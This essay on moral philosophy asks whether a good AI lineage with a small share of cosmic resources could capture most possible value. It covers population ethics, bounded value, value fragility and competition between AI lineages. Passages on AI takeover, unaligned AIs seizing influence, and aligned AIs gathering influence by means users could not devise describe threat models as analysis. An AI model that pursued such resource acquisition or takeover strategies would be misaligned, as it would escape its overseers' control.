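The critical level could also be uncomfortably high. If the background is mostly small animals with short lives, its average wellbeing is probably near zero or slightly negative. If it is mostly advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anything. If the average is higher than the good lineage can match, an average utilitarian would think the lineage makes the universe worse in proportion to the number of galaxies it fills.

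### Is the background big enough?

The animals that have already lived on Earth form a large enough background population for most purposes. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Fewer than ten billion people are alive now. Even if we count a mouse as a fiftieth of a human, past mammals far outnumber us.

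But a civilisation that spread across the cosmos and ran digital minds could create far more people than that. Tarsney and Thomas cite Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² hundred-year lives. If we compare all the vertebrates that have ever lived with that number, *k* is about 5 × 10⁻³², and an average utilitarian should think that a single galaxy achieves nearly all the possible value. The case for linear value on this scale therefore depends on life elsewhere in the universe, and Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of alien civilisations entirely speculative.

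They illustrate the problem by asking how much wellbeing a present generation, rounded to 10¹⁰ people, should give up to reduce the risk of losing a smaller future of 10¹⁷ people. With no background population, an average utilitarian would give up about 0.0002 per cent of present wellbeing for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. With a background of 10¹³, the figure rises to 0.4 per cent, but it still hardly depends on how many future people there would be. The average utilitarian agrees with the critical-level utilitarian only when the background reaches 10²⁰, well above the future population. For the critical-level utilitarian, such a reduction is worth more than all of the present generation's wellbeing.

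Uncertainty about the background weakens the argument further. Tarsney and Thomas leave the subject to future research, but a simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that 153 units of good exist elsewhere and a 10 per cent chance that none do. If value is the square root of total good, filling our cosmos adds 1 if the rest of the universe is empty and only 0.04 if it isn't. Most of the expected value therefore comes from the unlikely case, in which value is far from proportional to resources. A one per cent share of our cosmos is then worth about 7.6 per cent of the value of the whole, rather than 1 per cent. For an average utilitarian with the same uncertainty about the number of people elsewhere, it is worth about 95 per cent.

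Someone with a strongly curved value function should act largely as if our civilisation might be alone, unless they are nearly certain that the universe is full of life.

### Caring about only part of the universe

Someone could resist the large-universe argument by caring about happy people per universe, or per branch. Defenders of the argument find this about as arbitrary as caring about happy people per acre, because they see no reason why such a boundary should affect what a life is worth.

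A more plausible reply concerns variety. Running a recording of one perfect experience a trillion times may be worth barely more than running it once. If variety within our own branch matters, each newly settled star is more likely to repeat something that has already happened, so it adds less value. Defenders of proportional value answer that distance in space is no different from separation between branches. If variety across the whole multiverse matters instead, having more people in one branch could even make each of them more valuable, because a civilisation can make sure that its own members differ from one another but can't do this for people in other branches.

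Yet to many people, losing one of two identical Earths in our galaxy seems much less sad than a quantum coin toss that destroys the only Earth if it lands heads, even though half the copies survive in both cases. This intuition may be mistaken, but it gives some support to treating branches separately. The intuition that duplicates add less value also has limits, because a pig on a factory farm suffers no less when a million others are suffering in the same way.

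Someone could also ignore everything that our actions can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas give two main reasons against this. It means giving up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and it can set people with identical values against one another. They illustrate the second problem with two average utilitarians, called Ann and Bob here, who count only people still to come. Ann acts first and creates either someone with a wellbeing of 0, who will die before Bob acts, or someone with a wellbeing of −1, who will live alongside the people Bob creates. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

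If Ann makes the better choice and creates the person at 0, Bob creates one person at 6, because that gives him the higher average. If she makes the worse choice and creates the miserable person, he creates three people at 5, so that the misery lowers his average less. Ann's average is 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so she chooses to create the miserable person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

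On a difference-making view, the ceiling applies only to the value our own civilisation adds, so this view avoids the large-universe argument in a similar way. It is the main basis for concluding that a small share is enough.

### When similar civilisations fail together

If a vast universe contains many civilisations much like ours, people in them will often reason their way to the same conclusions as we do. Choosing to rely on one AI lineage is then a little like choosing for all those civilisations. Defenders of the large-universe argument accept this but think the correlation between our choices and those made elsewhere is too weak to matter, since most of the good in the universe would be in civilisations very unlike ours.

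The reply is stronger for risks that depend on the same fact everywhere. A quantum coin toss comes up heads in some branches and tails in others, so a bet on it wins in some branches. But a bet on an unknown digit of pi either wins in every branch or loses in every branch. If there is a fact about which values are right, backing one set of values is like betting on the digit of pi.

Consider a universe of 100 equal civilisations, with value equal to the square root of the fraction of the universe put to good use. There are ten candidate sets of values, equally likely to be right, and exactly one of them is. How the civilisations choose makes a large difference:

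| What the civilisations do | Expected value of the universe |
|---|---|
| Each gives everything to one lineage, and their chances of success are independent | 0.31 |
| All give everything to lineages with the same values | 0.10 |
| All divide their resources among the ten sets of values | 0.32 |
| One divides its resources, and the other 99 all back the same single set | 0.13 |

If civilisations fail independently, roughly a tenth of a large universe goes well whatever ours does, so hedging within our civilisation adds almost nothing. If every civilisation backs the same values, there is a 90 per cent chance that the whole universe is worthless, and the curvature of the value function matters as much as it would if only one civilisation existed.

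The last row shows that hedging can be worthwhile even if our decision influences nobody else's. If the shared values are wrong, our small good lineage is the only good thing in the universe. Because it starts from zero, where the curve is steepest, it raises the expected value of the universe by 0.03, even though our civilisation controls only a hundredth of the universe.

Whether value is proportional to resources therefore depends heavily on how widely civilisations share the same mistake. Suppose that civilisations like ours make up only one per cent of the universe, and that the rest have such varied values that a tenth of their resources certainly goes to good use. If all the civilisations like ours divide their resources instead of backing one set of values, the expected value of the universe rises by only about 0.00003. Value is then linear in resources for practical purposes, even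 though moral truth is the same everywhere.

The answer may also depend on what "right" means. MacAskill points out that people who don't believe in objective moral facts can read "the correct view" as whatever they would want after ideal reflection. On that reading, a civilisation of very different creatures doesn't fail when it rejects our values. The same standard of success applies only to civilisations whose members would end up wanting what we would want.

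### Why the other lineages may add little

We have assumed so far that resources produce no value unless they are in good hands, which may seem too harsh. A lineage with slightly wrong values might still fill its galaxies with happy people. If those galaxies were half as good as they could be, a future with only one per cent of resources in perfect hands and the rest in that lineage's hands would still be worth about half as much as the best possible future.

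Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to be fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are enormously better than nearly all the others. They think most uses would produce far less than half as much value as the best. If value adds up region by region, one arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of that arrangement as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet that flourishes for ages or as small as a brief moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation that wasn't looking for it would be unlikely to find anything nearly as good.

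Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence includes the fat-tailed distributions of wealth, city sizes, the popularity of books and music, citations of scientific papers, and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

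None of this evidence comes close to measuring what an advanced civilisation could do with a galaxy. Cities and citations grow through processes that have little to do with moral value. The survey measures intensity rather than value, and people may be poor judges of how intense their experiences were. The number of possible uses of matter is a more persuasive consideration. Human brains are all very similar, yet their best moments seem far better than their ordinary ones, and a civilisation that could design minds would have a much wider range of possible experiences to choose from.

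Another reason to expect fat tails is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill model each factor as a random number between 0 and 1 and multiply them together, so a civilisation that does well on all but one factor can still lose almost all the value. With five factors, one future in a thousand scores above 0.48, but a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034.

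Applying the same model to lineages shows how fat the tail has to be for a small, good lineage to add more value than all the others. In this example, a good lineage scores 1 on every factor and holds 1% of the cosmos, while the other lineages hold the rest and score randomly. With five factors, the others achieve 1/32 of the possible value per galaxy on average. That adds up to 3.1% of the cosmos's possible value, three times the good lineage's 1%. With ten factors, the others add 0.1%, a tenth of what the good lineage adds.

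A good lineage with one per cent of the cosmos contributes more value than all the rest only if the rest achieve less than about one per cent of the possible value per galaxy. So even if fat tails mean that the other 99 per cent wastes most of its possible value, it can still produce more in total than the good lineage.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about the tail has much the same effect as a fat tail. Suppose that an ordinary use of a galaxy yields 1 unit of value, and that the best use is equally likely to yield 2 units or a million. The best use then yields 500,001 units on average, so the ordinary use looks almost worthless in comparison, despite a 50% chance that it is half as good as the best. This reasoning is sound if a unit means the same thing in both cases, as it might when we are uncertain how intense bliss can get. It is much less clear that the reasoning is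 sound when we are uncertain which moral theory is right.

If value levels off early, poor use of resources matters less because quantity can make up for it. With *k* = 0.001, a cosmos in which every galaxy achieves one per cent of what it could is worth 0.91, even without a good lineage.

### How fragile is value?

The worry about other lineages has an older form in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will be good only if someone steers it towards a quite specific set of human values, and that getting them slightly wrong might lose everything. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) states the more general claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after careful reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will by default be quite low in value for the other.

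The supposed mechanism is that similar values agree about ordinary cases but disagree about extreme ones. For example, rival theories of wellbeing would disagree in a civilisation that could design minds.

Dividing the future among many lineages wouldn't obviously help. The standard example of an AI with worthless goals is one that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith asks what would happen if many AIs, each with a different worthless goal, divided up the universe, and the natural answer is a mixture of paperclips, staples and thumb tacks. He acknowledges that many people expect a world with several powers to turn out better, perhaps because the powers would influence one another in healthy ways, but he hasn't found a convincing account of why it would be better by the standards of someone whose values none of them share.

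But Carlsmith doubts that value is as fragile as this suggests. The paperclip example exaggerates the problem, because paperclips differ greatly, not slightly, from what people want. A fairer test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is far less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before its behaviour became worthless to us. Powerful agents also may not all push their goals to the limit. When Carlsmith tries to imagine the futures that various other people would choose after reflection, he wouldn't be surprised if they were pretty great.

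Different starting points may also lead to the same values. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on one person would often agree after reflection. If so, two lineages that differ today might both turn out to be good. This is compatible with fragility, because a wide range of starting points could lead to the right values even if the slightest error in the final values were disastrous.

A little concern for others could also matter a great deal. Carlsmith thinks it can easily make value less fragile, especially among agents who can get most of what they want from modest resources. Suppose a good lineage has one per cent of the cosmos, and each of the other lineages devotes one per cent of its share to what the good lineage values. If value is linear, the total rises from 0.01 to 0.0199, so the other lineages' contributions add almost as much value as the good lineage's own share.

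Carlsmith presents these as loose reflections and asks for more rigorous work on when value is fragile, so they don't refute the claim. But they make it risky to assume that every other lineage is worth exactly nothing.

Fragility also weakens the large-universe argument, at least for views on which diminishing returns apply to the total amount of good. If slightly wrong values waste nearly everything, most alien civilisations waste nearly everything, and the universe contains much less good than we would expect from its size. Suppose that one civilisation in ten thousand has good values and that there are 153 times our cosmic resources elsewhere. The background good is then about 0.015 of what our civilisation could create. Under square-root value, a one per cent share of our resources is worth 0.04 of the value of them all, four times what it would be worth if value were linear. If the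 universe is a million times larger than the part we can reach, which nobody can rule out, the background good is large again and the share is worth 0.01.

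## Why might a small share be enough for nearly all the value?

The view that value is linear in resources has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People bargain instead of fighting, animals hardly suffer, and Earth is a natural paradise. But this civilisation never leaves the solar system, and about 10²² stars are within reach. On the linear view, the utopia achieves at most about one part in 10²² of the value that was possible. A gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, would then be about 10¹⁷ times better than a guarantee of the utopia.

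### What the utopia shows about the ceiling

People are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities, so MacAskill has also suggested a gamble that avoids them. Someone can have the utopia for certain, or take a 10 per cent chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If value is linear in size, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 20, or two utopias, so it is the better choice, which MacAskill finds very hard to accept.

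Anyone who refuses this gamble must think that returns diminish somewhere between one star and twenty, but we can infer little from this about the value of a lineage's one per cent share of the cosmos. Suppose the first star's utopia is worth 1 and every later one is worth 0.4. Twenty are then worth 8.6, and a 10 per cent chance of them is worth only 0.86, so it makes sense to refuse. But returns are constant from the second star onwards, so a one per cent share of the cosmos is still worth one per cent of the total. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of stars, twenty utopias are worth only 4.5 times as much as one, so it again makes sense to refuse, but a one per cent share is worth 10 per cent of the total.

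The conclusion that a small share is enough requires the stronger judgement that a utopia around one star already has most of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill thinks that people who believe value has a ceiling mostly do so because of common-sense intuition, and that this intuition would put the ceiling so low in cosmic terms that a solar-system utopia is more than halfway to it. If the utopia is exactly halfway, the levelling-off function has a *k* of about 10⁻²², so a one per cent share falls short of full value by about one part in 10²⁰, and even a lineage with a single galaxy would achieve nearly all the value.

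The gamble risks killing everyone alive, so people may refuse it out of concern for those people rather than because further happy lives add little. This makes the intuition harder to trust. A cleaner test would be to ask people which civilisation they would start in an empty universe, where nobody yet exists to lose anything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest another source of error. People tend to think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, and then get used to having it. After long enough in the utopia, they might see how much better things could still be. They might also never notice the absence of further people, even if those people would have been glad to exist.

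### Paradoxes of value without a ceiling

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a different reason to want a ceiling. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

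Every theory for ranking uncertain prospects has to do one of three things here:

- A *timid* theory allows someone to refuse a swap however large the new prize. For some prize, even a slight drop in its probability cannot be made up for by any increase in its size.
- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain prize, no matter how good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger but still finite one.
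- A *non-transitive* theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

Ranking prospects by expected value leads to recklessness exactly when value has no upper limit, and to timidity exactly when it has one. The problems with recklessness are therefore reasons to believe that value has an upper limit.

One such problem comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Every prize is finite, so the gamble is better than any of its possible results, and someone who played it would always want to swap their winnings for another go. This violates the very plausible principle that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than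 the other prospect. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories must reject either this principle or an even more plausible one, and that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory.

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some huge finite prize is better than a certain utopia, the same chance of an infinite prize must also be better. Someone whose values are unbounded should then give up any finite future for any chance, however small, of an infinite one.

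A ceiling on value also creates problems. Suppose an engineer has a machine with a 10 per cent chance of saving a thousand lives, and can modify it to save ten thousand instead, except that one time in a hundred it saves only 999. The engineer can repeat the modification, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and reducing the number saved in the bad case by one. After a thousand modifications, the machine saves nobody in the bad case. Each modification seems a clear improvement, yet a timid theory may have to say that the original machine was at least as good as the final one.

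A ceiling on value can also make people extremely cautious. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the ceiling, and someone must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but adds one extra second of misery on tails. With the ceiling, that person should choose the first. Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible for many kinds of good, and they don't settle on either.

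The bigger difficulty for a small AI lineage is that these paradoxes require a ceiling but don't show how high it is. On Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² hundred-year lives, cosmic resources could support 10⁵⁴ years of life. If the devil's tickets are for years of happy life lived by anyone, only 54 swaps are physically possible, and the ticket still has a 95 per cent chance of working after all of them. Someone with linear value could accept every swap without looking reckless.

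A ceiling on value well beyond what the reachable universe can provide would solve the rest of the problem. Suppose value follows the levelling-off curve and reaches half its limit at a thousand times our cosmic resources. It is then sensible to stop after 60 swaps, with a 94 per cent chance of the prize. But on that curve a one per cent share of the cosmos is worth 0.01 of the whole, just as under linear value.

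### Lives that add less and less

Some theories of population ethics produce diminishing returns directly. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, trace the idea back at least to Thomas Aquinas, who observed that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. They cite Thomas Hurka's 1983 work for the modern version, in which one more member of a species is generally worth more when fewer already exist. In a related theory from 1989, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies a population's average wellbeing by a function of its size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit.

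In these theories, the saturation point can be almost anywhere, depending on how quickly the value of an extra life falls. The table assumes that lives are equally good, that nobody exists elsewhere, and that the cosmos can support 10⁵² lives, or 10³⁰ per star.

| Value of the *n*th life | One star | One per cent of the cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the first | 10⁻²² | 0.01 |
| The first life's value divided by √*n* | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.10 |
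| The first life's value divided by *n* | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Falling towards a ceiling, half reached at a trillion lives | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, value has no ceiling, yet one star is enough for more than half the value the whole cosmos could provide. How close a small lineage can come to the full value depends on how much the curve flattens within the reachable universe, not on whether it would eventually stop rising.

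Many people are drawn to these theories to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and that motive can help locate the ceiling. Suppose that ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 should be better than any number of people with a wellbeing of 1. On Ng's formula, the second population can never be worth more than 1 times the limit of the size function, so ten billion people must be enough to take that function past one per cent of its limit. With the levelling-off curve, value then reaches halfway at no more than about a trillion people, whom one star could easily support.

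Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) sets the weaker requirement that there be some population of excellent lives that no population of barely good lives can exceed in value. If that population can be arbitrarily large, so can the halfway point. A low ceiling therefore follows only from the conviction that a fairly ordinary number of wonderful lives is enough, which is very close to the original intuition about the utopia.

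### Copies and near-copies

The remaining argument for a ceiling is that a civilisation may run out of new worthwhile things to do. Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case in which we live in a simulation that runs as 100 identical copies, in step, on separate servers. The operators are nearly out of money. They can either shut down 99 copies and be certain of keeping one, or take a bet with a 1 per cent chance of saving all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

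Both options leave one surviving copy on average, so someone who gives every copy full value should be indifferent between them. Wei Dai would keep the one copy for certain and expects most people to agree, because further identical copies seem to add little once one is safe. In the post, Dai offers no theory to explain this preference and points out that it conflicts with utilitarianism, which counts each individual separately.

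Risk aversion alone doesn't explain the preference. People are usually cautious with money because the last dollar is worth less to them than the first, so someone who is cautious about copies still has to explain why the hundredth copy is worth less than the first. A reader of the post raised a better objection, which supposes that someone else will certainly keep another 50 copies running. Indifference then seems much more reasonable, which suggests that people may mainly care about not losing the last copy.

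Even if exact copies add nothing, the saturation point could still be far beyond our reach. A lineage could make each life different by varying small details, such as the colour of an object in the background. Only 173 such yes-or-no details would be enough to make 10⁵² lives all different, so a lineage could fill the whole cosmos without repeating a life.

Value therefore has a low ceiling only if near-copies also add little. Forethought has turned this idea into a formal theory, which treats every possible kind of experience as a point on a map, with similar kinds close together. A happy experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. Each further experience of the same kind brightens that area by less, up to a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map. In a toy version with nine regions, the value of a world that endlessly repeats one experience stays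 below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

This gives someone a principled reason to stop accepting the devil's trades. At some point, a tenfold increase in happy life could only add more of what is already abundant, which isn't worth even a small extra risk of losing everything.

MacAskill says in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that, on this theory, a second exact copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and a slightly altered copy adds about the same. Another copy adds much less value only when an enormous number of similar experiences already exist.

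Forethought thinks that getting close to the ceiling on value would probably take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. As an illustration, it also considers a case where getting halfway to the limit for a single type takes more than trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. Multiplying these figures gives 10⁶⁰ replicas, a hundred million times the number of lives the cosmos could support. In that case, value would be very nearly linear in cosmic resources.

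But by default the theory counts experiences, not lives. If each second of a life counts as one experience, the cosmos could support about 3 × 10⁶¹ experiences. On the levelling-off curve, a one per cent share spread evenly across all the types would then be worth about 0.25, compared with 0.01 if we count lives. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that variety does not by itself make a small share sufficient.

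How a lineage uses its share may also matter as much as the share's size. MacAskill warns that even a future full of joyful and very diverse lives would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they all came from a small part of the range of possible lives. For example, a civilisation might create many kinds of human-like life but nothing stranger. If its values restricted it to a hundredth of that range, it could never achieve more than a hundredth of the attainable value, however many galaxies it had.

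Variety may also be only one of several good things. Baum and Owe conclude that many kinds of diversity are valuable in themselves, but that this value may be weak compared with other values. Suppose a tenth of attainable value came from variety, and a one per cent share of resources were enough to get nearly all of that tenth. If the other nine tenths grew in proportion to resources, the share would be worth about 0.11 of the attainable value.

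### A ceiling on the difference we make

The low ceiling must also apply to the value of what happens in our civilisation's domain. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe probably leaves value nearly linear in our own resources, so anyone arguing that a small share is enough needs a difference-making view. On such a view, what matters is what happens inside our domain, however many others there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. How to count bad things inside the bubble is a further complication.

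The main objection is that such views can favour a prospect plainly worse for the universe. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin toss. In a version with two civilisations, a distant one that we can't influence creates 10 units of good if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. We have to choose between two plans before the toss.

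| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good that exists whatever we do | 10 | 0 |
| Total if we choose the steady plan, which always adds 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total if we choose the risky plan, which adds 0 or 21 | 10 | 21 |

The universe has an even chance of containing 10 or 20 units of good under the steady plan, and 10 or 21 under the risky plan. The risky plan is therefore better for the universe. Only the order of heads and tails makes the steady plan look attractive. The risky plan *stochastically dominates* the steady one, meaning that it has at least as high a probability of reaching any given level of goodness, and a higher probability for some levels.

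Now suppose we value only our own contribution, and that a contribution of *x* units is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). The steady plan is sure to contribute 10 units, so it is worth 10/11, or 0.91. The risky plan has an even chance of contributing 0 or 21 units, so it is worth half of 21/22, or 0.48. Even if the 21 were raised to a trillion, the risky plan would be worth slightly less than 0.5, so someone who valued their contribution this way would still choose the steady plan.

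Greaves and colleagues argue that nobody who purely wants the world to be better could be averse to risk in the difference they make. Their objection doesn't apply to someone who maximises the expected good they add, but for that person value is linear in the good they add.

Groups of people with these preferences can also defeat their own purposes. In one example, two donors can each save two lives while causing a slight harm, or back a risky project that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both donors choose the safe option, they save four lives and cause two slight harms. They would save just as many lives without causing any harm if both took the risk, but a sufficiently cautious donor still chooses the safe option.

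The same thing could happen with AI lineages on a much larger scale. Suppose a million civilisations each choose between a guarantee that one per cent of their region ends up in good hands and an independent coin toss for all of it. With a ceiling on each civilisation's own contribution and *k* = 0.001, the guarantee is worth 0.91 and the coin toss 0.5, so every civilisation takes the guarantee. One per cent of the universe then goes to good use, whereas almost exactly half would have if they had all tossed coins.

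### Can a low ceiling survive the objection?

One response is to repair difference-making views so that they respect dominance. *Better difference-making views* proposes sorting the possible outcomes so that it no longer matters which result goes with heads and which with tails. A simple way is to list the possible totals from worst to best and compare them in order. Doing nothing leads to 0 or 10, the steady plan to 10 or 20, and the risky plan to 10 or 21. The steady plan improves both the worse and the better total by 10. The risky plan improves them by 10 and 11, so it now wins, as dominance requires.

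Sorting can also remove the advantage of a small, certain share. Suppose the good elsewhere could be anything from 0 to 100 times what our civilisation could create, with every amount equally likely. A certain one per cent share for a good lineage raises every possible total by 0.01. A 50% chance of everything raises almost every total in the sorted list by 0.5, because the uncertainty about our own result is small compared with the uncertainty about the good elsewhere. With *k* = 0.001, the certain share is still worth 0.91, but the 50% chance is now worth over 0.99. Hedging loses its advantage for the same reason. Ten lineages, each with a one in ten chance, together raise almost every sorted total by 0.1, and so does a single lineage with the same chance.

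This applies to more than one repair. When the amount of good elsewhere is uncertain enough, the option with more expected good usually dominates, unless its advantage depends on a very small chance of an enormous payoff. Any view consistent with dominance must then rank most options much as linear value does. A low ceiling on value substantially changes that ranking only if the amount of good elsewhere is nearly certain, for example because the rest of the universe is known to be empty.

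Someone could instead deny that dominance matters here. Greaves and colleagues allow that considerations other than benevolence may be relevant, and discuss whether a wish for a more meaningful life could justify caring about the difference one makes oneself. A civilisation might similarly want its own history to go well, whatever happens in other galaxies. That wish is understandable, but it concerns our part in the universe, so it gives little support to the claim that a small share achieves nearly all the good our civilisation could do.

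Defenders of a low ceiling can point out that value without any ceiling violates a dominance principle too, as the St Petersburg gamble shows. That problem is less serious, though, because it requires a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas a single coin toss is enough to cause trouble for a low ceiling on our own contribution. A high ceiling on the value of the whole universe avoids both problems, and on that view a one per cent share is worth about one per cent as much as the whole.

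The theory of varied experience offers another way to avoid this problem. Its ceiling on value applies to the whole universe, but good things elsewhere affect how much value we can add only if they resemble what we would create. If alien lives are very unlike ours, they leave out the kinds of experience we would create. Our civilisation could then have diminishing returns even in a crowded universe, without giving special weight to its own contribution.

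This stops working if the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every kind of experience infinitely many times already. Each kind would then already contribute as much value as it can, and nothing we did could add to the total. Forethought accepts that we may well live in such a universe, and leans towards treating further happy experiences as infinitely small improvements. But the value curve is then so flat that it doesn't bend noticeably over any finite addition. So if a good lineage's share is finite, twice as many happy experiences of a given kind are worth twice as much, and value is linear again.

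## Would a good minority keep its share under competition?

Every calculation so far has assumed that each lineage keeps the share it starts with. But lineages will compete before and during their expansion, and one that spends part of its resources on making lives go well has less left for growth. If good values are a handicap, a lineage that starts with one per cent of everything could end up with far less.

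### Copying what works

The main reason to think good values needn't be a handicap is the strategy-stealing assumption, proposed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, whatever plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and an aligned AI could use a similar plan to gain about as much, and decide later what to do with it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates this with a utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips. Both need galaxies, so the utilitarian can copy everything the AI does until the very end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the AI makes paperclips.

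The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

A similar symmetry argument applies to lineages. Suppose a hundred equally strong lineages compete for a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike, and ninety-nine of them are good and work together. Each good lineage can do whatever the hundredth does. If they all do, nothing sets the hundredth apart, so on average it gets a hundredth of the total and the good lineages get the other 99 per cent. By the minimax theorem of game theory, they can secure this average share without knowing their rival's plan, as long as they can choose at random among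 their own plans.

Symmetry protects a good majority, but it doesn't guarantee that a good minority keeps any of its share. If only one of the hundred lineages is good, it can't copy what the other 99 do together. Suppose the rules let any majority vote to divide up everyone else's holdings. These rules treat all lineages alike and the total is fixed, yet 99 lineages can vote to take everything from the hundredth.

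A minority can still copy any strategy that works equally well at any scale. If a hundred times as many probes claim a hundred times as many galaxies, a lineage with 1 per cent of the resources can invest the same fraction as its rivals and keep its share. Its share shrinks if size itself is an advantage. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three points at which one actor could take control: on Earth, during the capture of the Sun's energy, and during the settlement of the galaxy. Commenting on the post, Tom Davidson describes a model in which growth accelerates, so that an actor with more than half of all resources who refuses to trade gets an ever larger fraction of world output. In an extreme version, each party's growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time a party with 99 per cent has grown tenfold, one with 1 per cent has grown by less than 1 per cent,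 and its share has fallen to 0.1 per cent.

A late start can have a similar effect. The post estimates that someone who began building solar collectors around the Sun four years after a rival would need about 80 times the rival's initial investment to catch up. One commenter doubts that such a gap would arise, since everyone with the technology would know what was at stake and start at once.

### Where good values get in the way

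Some strategies are off limits to a good lineage. If it won't lie or steal, it can't copy a rival that does. If the most productive workforce suffers, the lineage can't copy it without creating the suffering it most wants to prevent. Carlsmith adds that good lineages may have fragile biological humans to protect, and may spend resources on keeping their values stable while rivals don't care what their descendants want. These handicaps are probably worst early, when the lineages share one planet and deal with one another constantly.

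Caution can also be a weakness. Wei Dai, a critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of victory and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options, but the button now gives B the 60 per cent chance. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

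Given the chance, B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 3. For A, passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins because it would rather risk ruin than let A win, and A can't copy that preference without changing its values.

But the result depends on how much A values a world run by B. If B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press the button first. A good lineage that expected its rivals to waste nearly everything would therefore be less willing to give way, although it would be taking a 40 per cent risk of ruining everyone.

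Dai objects more generally that the symmetry argument requires a fixed total, and competition can destroy much of what the parties are competing for. In a simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each has burned. Each burns half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally, which they could have done by burning almost nothing, and a quarter of the total is gone.

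In the same model, competition favours small players. Suppose one player starts with 1 per cent of the first galaxy and the other with 99 per cent. The small player burns everything it has, the large one burns 9 per cent of a galaxy, and the small one wins a tenth of the second galaxy. Its share of what remains is about 5 per cent, up from 1. The large player could burn more, but each further unit burned would win it less than one unit in return. The small player's gain depends heavily on how the players divide the second galaxy. If it went entirely to whoever burned more, the small player would win none of it.

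Researchers disagree about how much energy a real race would use. Some think a tiny fraction of a galaxy's energy could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the speed of light, so using more would hardly help. Others point out that each further gain in speed takes much more energy than the last, and that rivals could always send more ships.

Dai also questions whether an AI that defers to people could copy the best strategies. It would have to respect its users' mistakes, and they might not understand a subtle plan well enough to approve it. Christiano replies that people want to stay informed and in control, so an AI that served them well would gather influence for them to use later, even by means they couldn't have devised. He accepts that people may care less about the distant future than unaligned AI systems do, which could give those systems a one-time advantage. Dai answers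 that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value, though the loss would be small if value saturates early enough.

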